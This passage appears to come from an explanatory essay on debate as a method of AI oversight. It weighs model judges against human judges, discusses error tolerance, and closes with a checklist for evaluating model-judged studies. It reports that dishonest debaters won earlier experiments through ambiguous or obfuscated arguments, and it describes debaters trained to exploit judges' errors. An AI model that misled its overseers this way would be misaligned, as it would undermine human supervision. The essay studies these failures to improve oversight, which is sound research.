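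Irving replied with two options. Where more effort gives better answers, researchers can compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. This gives some idea of $\varepsilon$ if they also know the distribution of questions, which is hard to determine. Otherwise, they can raise $\varepsilon$ until the procedure is no longer useful, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

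The comparison with expert teams at least measures people, but it will miss any error the teams share with ordinary judges. Raising $\varepsilon$ as far as possible shows only how much error the procedure can tolerate. If people are wrong on 8% of questions and the procedure stops being useful above 3%, a developer would set $\varepsilon$ just under 3% and have no guarantee, because people's actual error rate is higher.

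Wei Dai also gave an analogy suggesting that Bob may have too much power. In it, the oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so Bob could reject every useful answer and stay within his limit. A debate about one unusual AI system might have the same problem if $\varepsilon$ covers every question people are ever asked. Irving's reply addressed only how to set $\varepsilon$.

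Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued for a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, ill or under stress, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. Any fixed list of questions that people get wrong could therefore miss new errors that an opponent causes by how it asks. A model judge that never tires would be a poor way to study such errors.

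Irving argues that the procedure is safe if errors stay within $\varepsilon$, and model judges can help test that conditional claim. An experimenter could take a model that answers a set of simple questions correctly, make it answer a chosen 3% wrongly, and train debaters to exploit those errors. If the debates still led to correct answers, that would be evidence that the procedure tolerates errors of that kind, whether or not the model resembles people. The experimenter would still need to test people to find out whether their errors stay within 3%.

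### The best case for using models

The case for using a model in place of people is strongest when the final test still uses people. Suppose an experimenter has 40 designs, of which five would work well with people, and can afford to test only four with human judges. Choosing the four at random gives a 43% chance of including at least one good design. If screening with a model makes each good design three times as likely to be picked as a bad one, the chance rises to about 77%. Even a mediocre stand-in can therefore be useful, as long as the experimenter doesn't report the designs it rejected as failures of human oversight.

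Models can also cover far more conditions than people can. Khan and colleagues' tournament produced 80 win rates from a set of 291 questions. If each win rate covers the whole set, that is more than 23,000 verdicts. At the pace of the study's human judges, people would have needed at least 3,600 hours to reach that many, and each person would have needed a new story for every verdict. By testing many conditions with models, researchers can find out whether a result depends on the choice of debater or the length of the debate before they recruit human judges.

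Researchers can also repeat a test exactly with a language model because, unlike a person, it won't remember the first attempt. Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo each debate twice, swapping the positions of the answers, and it sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. If the model is open, so that no company can withdraw it, another laboratory could repeat such a test years later and change only one detail.

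### The case for studying people

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda proposes experiments on people because limited attention, biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots can cause human supervision to fail. These include studies of whether to give confident raters more weight, whether discussion helps, how long raters should take, and whether they ignore an AI assistant or follow it too readily. People and models have differed on several of these questions, including confidence and the effect of pooling verdicts.

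The agenda also takes up Irving and Askell's idea of using people in the AI roles. Earlier experiments of this kind at OpenAI showed that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard to find. Researchers proposed cross-examination to counter ambiguity, but later human studies, including the one by Michael and colleagues, didn't use it.

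Prover-estimator debate is a newer procedure meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability. According to the agenda, nobody had tested it empirically. The procedure depends on stability, meaning that small changes in the inputs must not reverse the final answer. Using a model in place of people could make the procedure look more stable than it is, since a single prompted model usually varies much less than a group of people.

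In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue more broadly that developers rely on human judgment at every stage of alignment, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, but that researchers have hardly examined its cognitive and social properties. They identify five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited ability to reason about what would otherwise have happened, and limited expertise for checking answers. Hiding a text from a model imitates a small part of the limited expertise bottleneck.

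The human evidence needed to validate a stand-in is often missing too. In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and other colleagues note that psychologists have documented many distortions in how people compare options. For example, an irrelevant third option can change a preference, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. But researchers have rarely applied this work to judgments of open-ended text. Until they do, an experimenter can measure how strongly such a distortion affects a model judge but will have no human measurement to compare it with.

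Experiments with human judges still require extrapolating from today's debaters to the far more capable systems that people may have to supervise, but they avoid having to extrapolate from model judges to human ones.

### Checklist for reading a model-judged study

1. Identify whose judgment the conclusion is about. If it concerns the model that gave the verdicts, no stand-in is involved.
2. Find the judge's accuracy without help. A judge that already knows the answers can't show how much a procedure helps someone who doesn't.
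3. Subtract the margin of error from the reported lead. If less than about 12 points remain, treat the ranking as unsettled for people.
4. Disregard the exact size of the benefit unless people judged a random sample under every procedure.
5. Check whether the model and people were wrong on the same questions, and how often two people agreed.
6. Find out which judge the debaters adapted to. Success against debaters trained on a model doesn't show resistance to debaters trained on people.
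7. Trace any failure to the debaters, the materials or the judge. A failure that comes from the judge needs a human test.
8. For a safety claim, look for human error rates on the questions that trained debaters produce. An average over ordinary questions is not enough.
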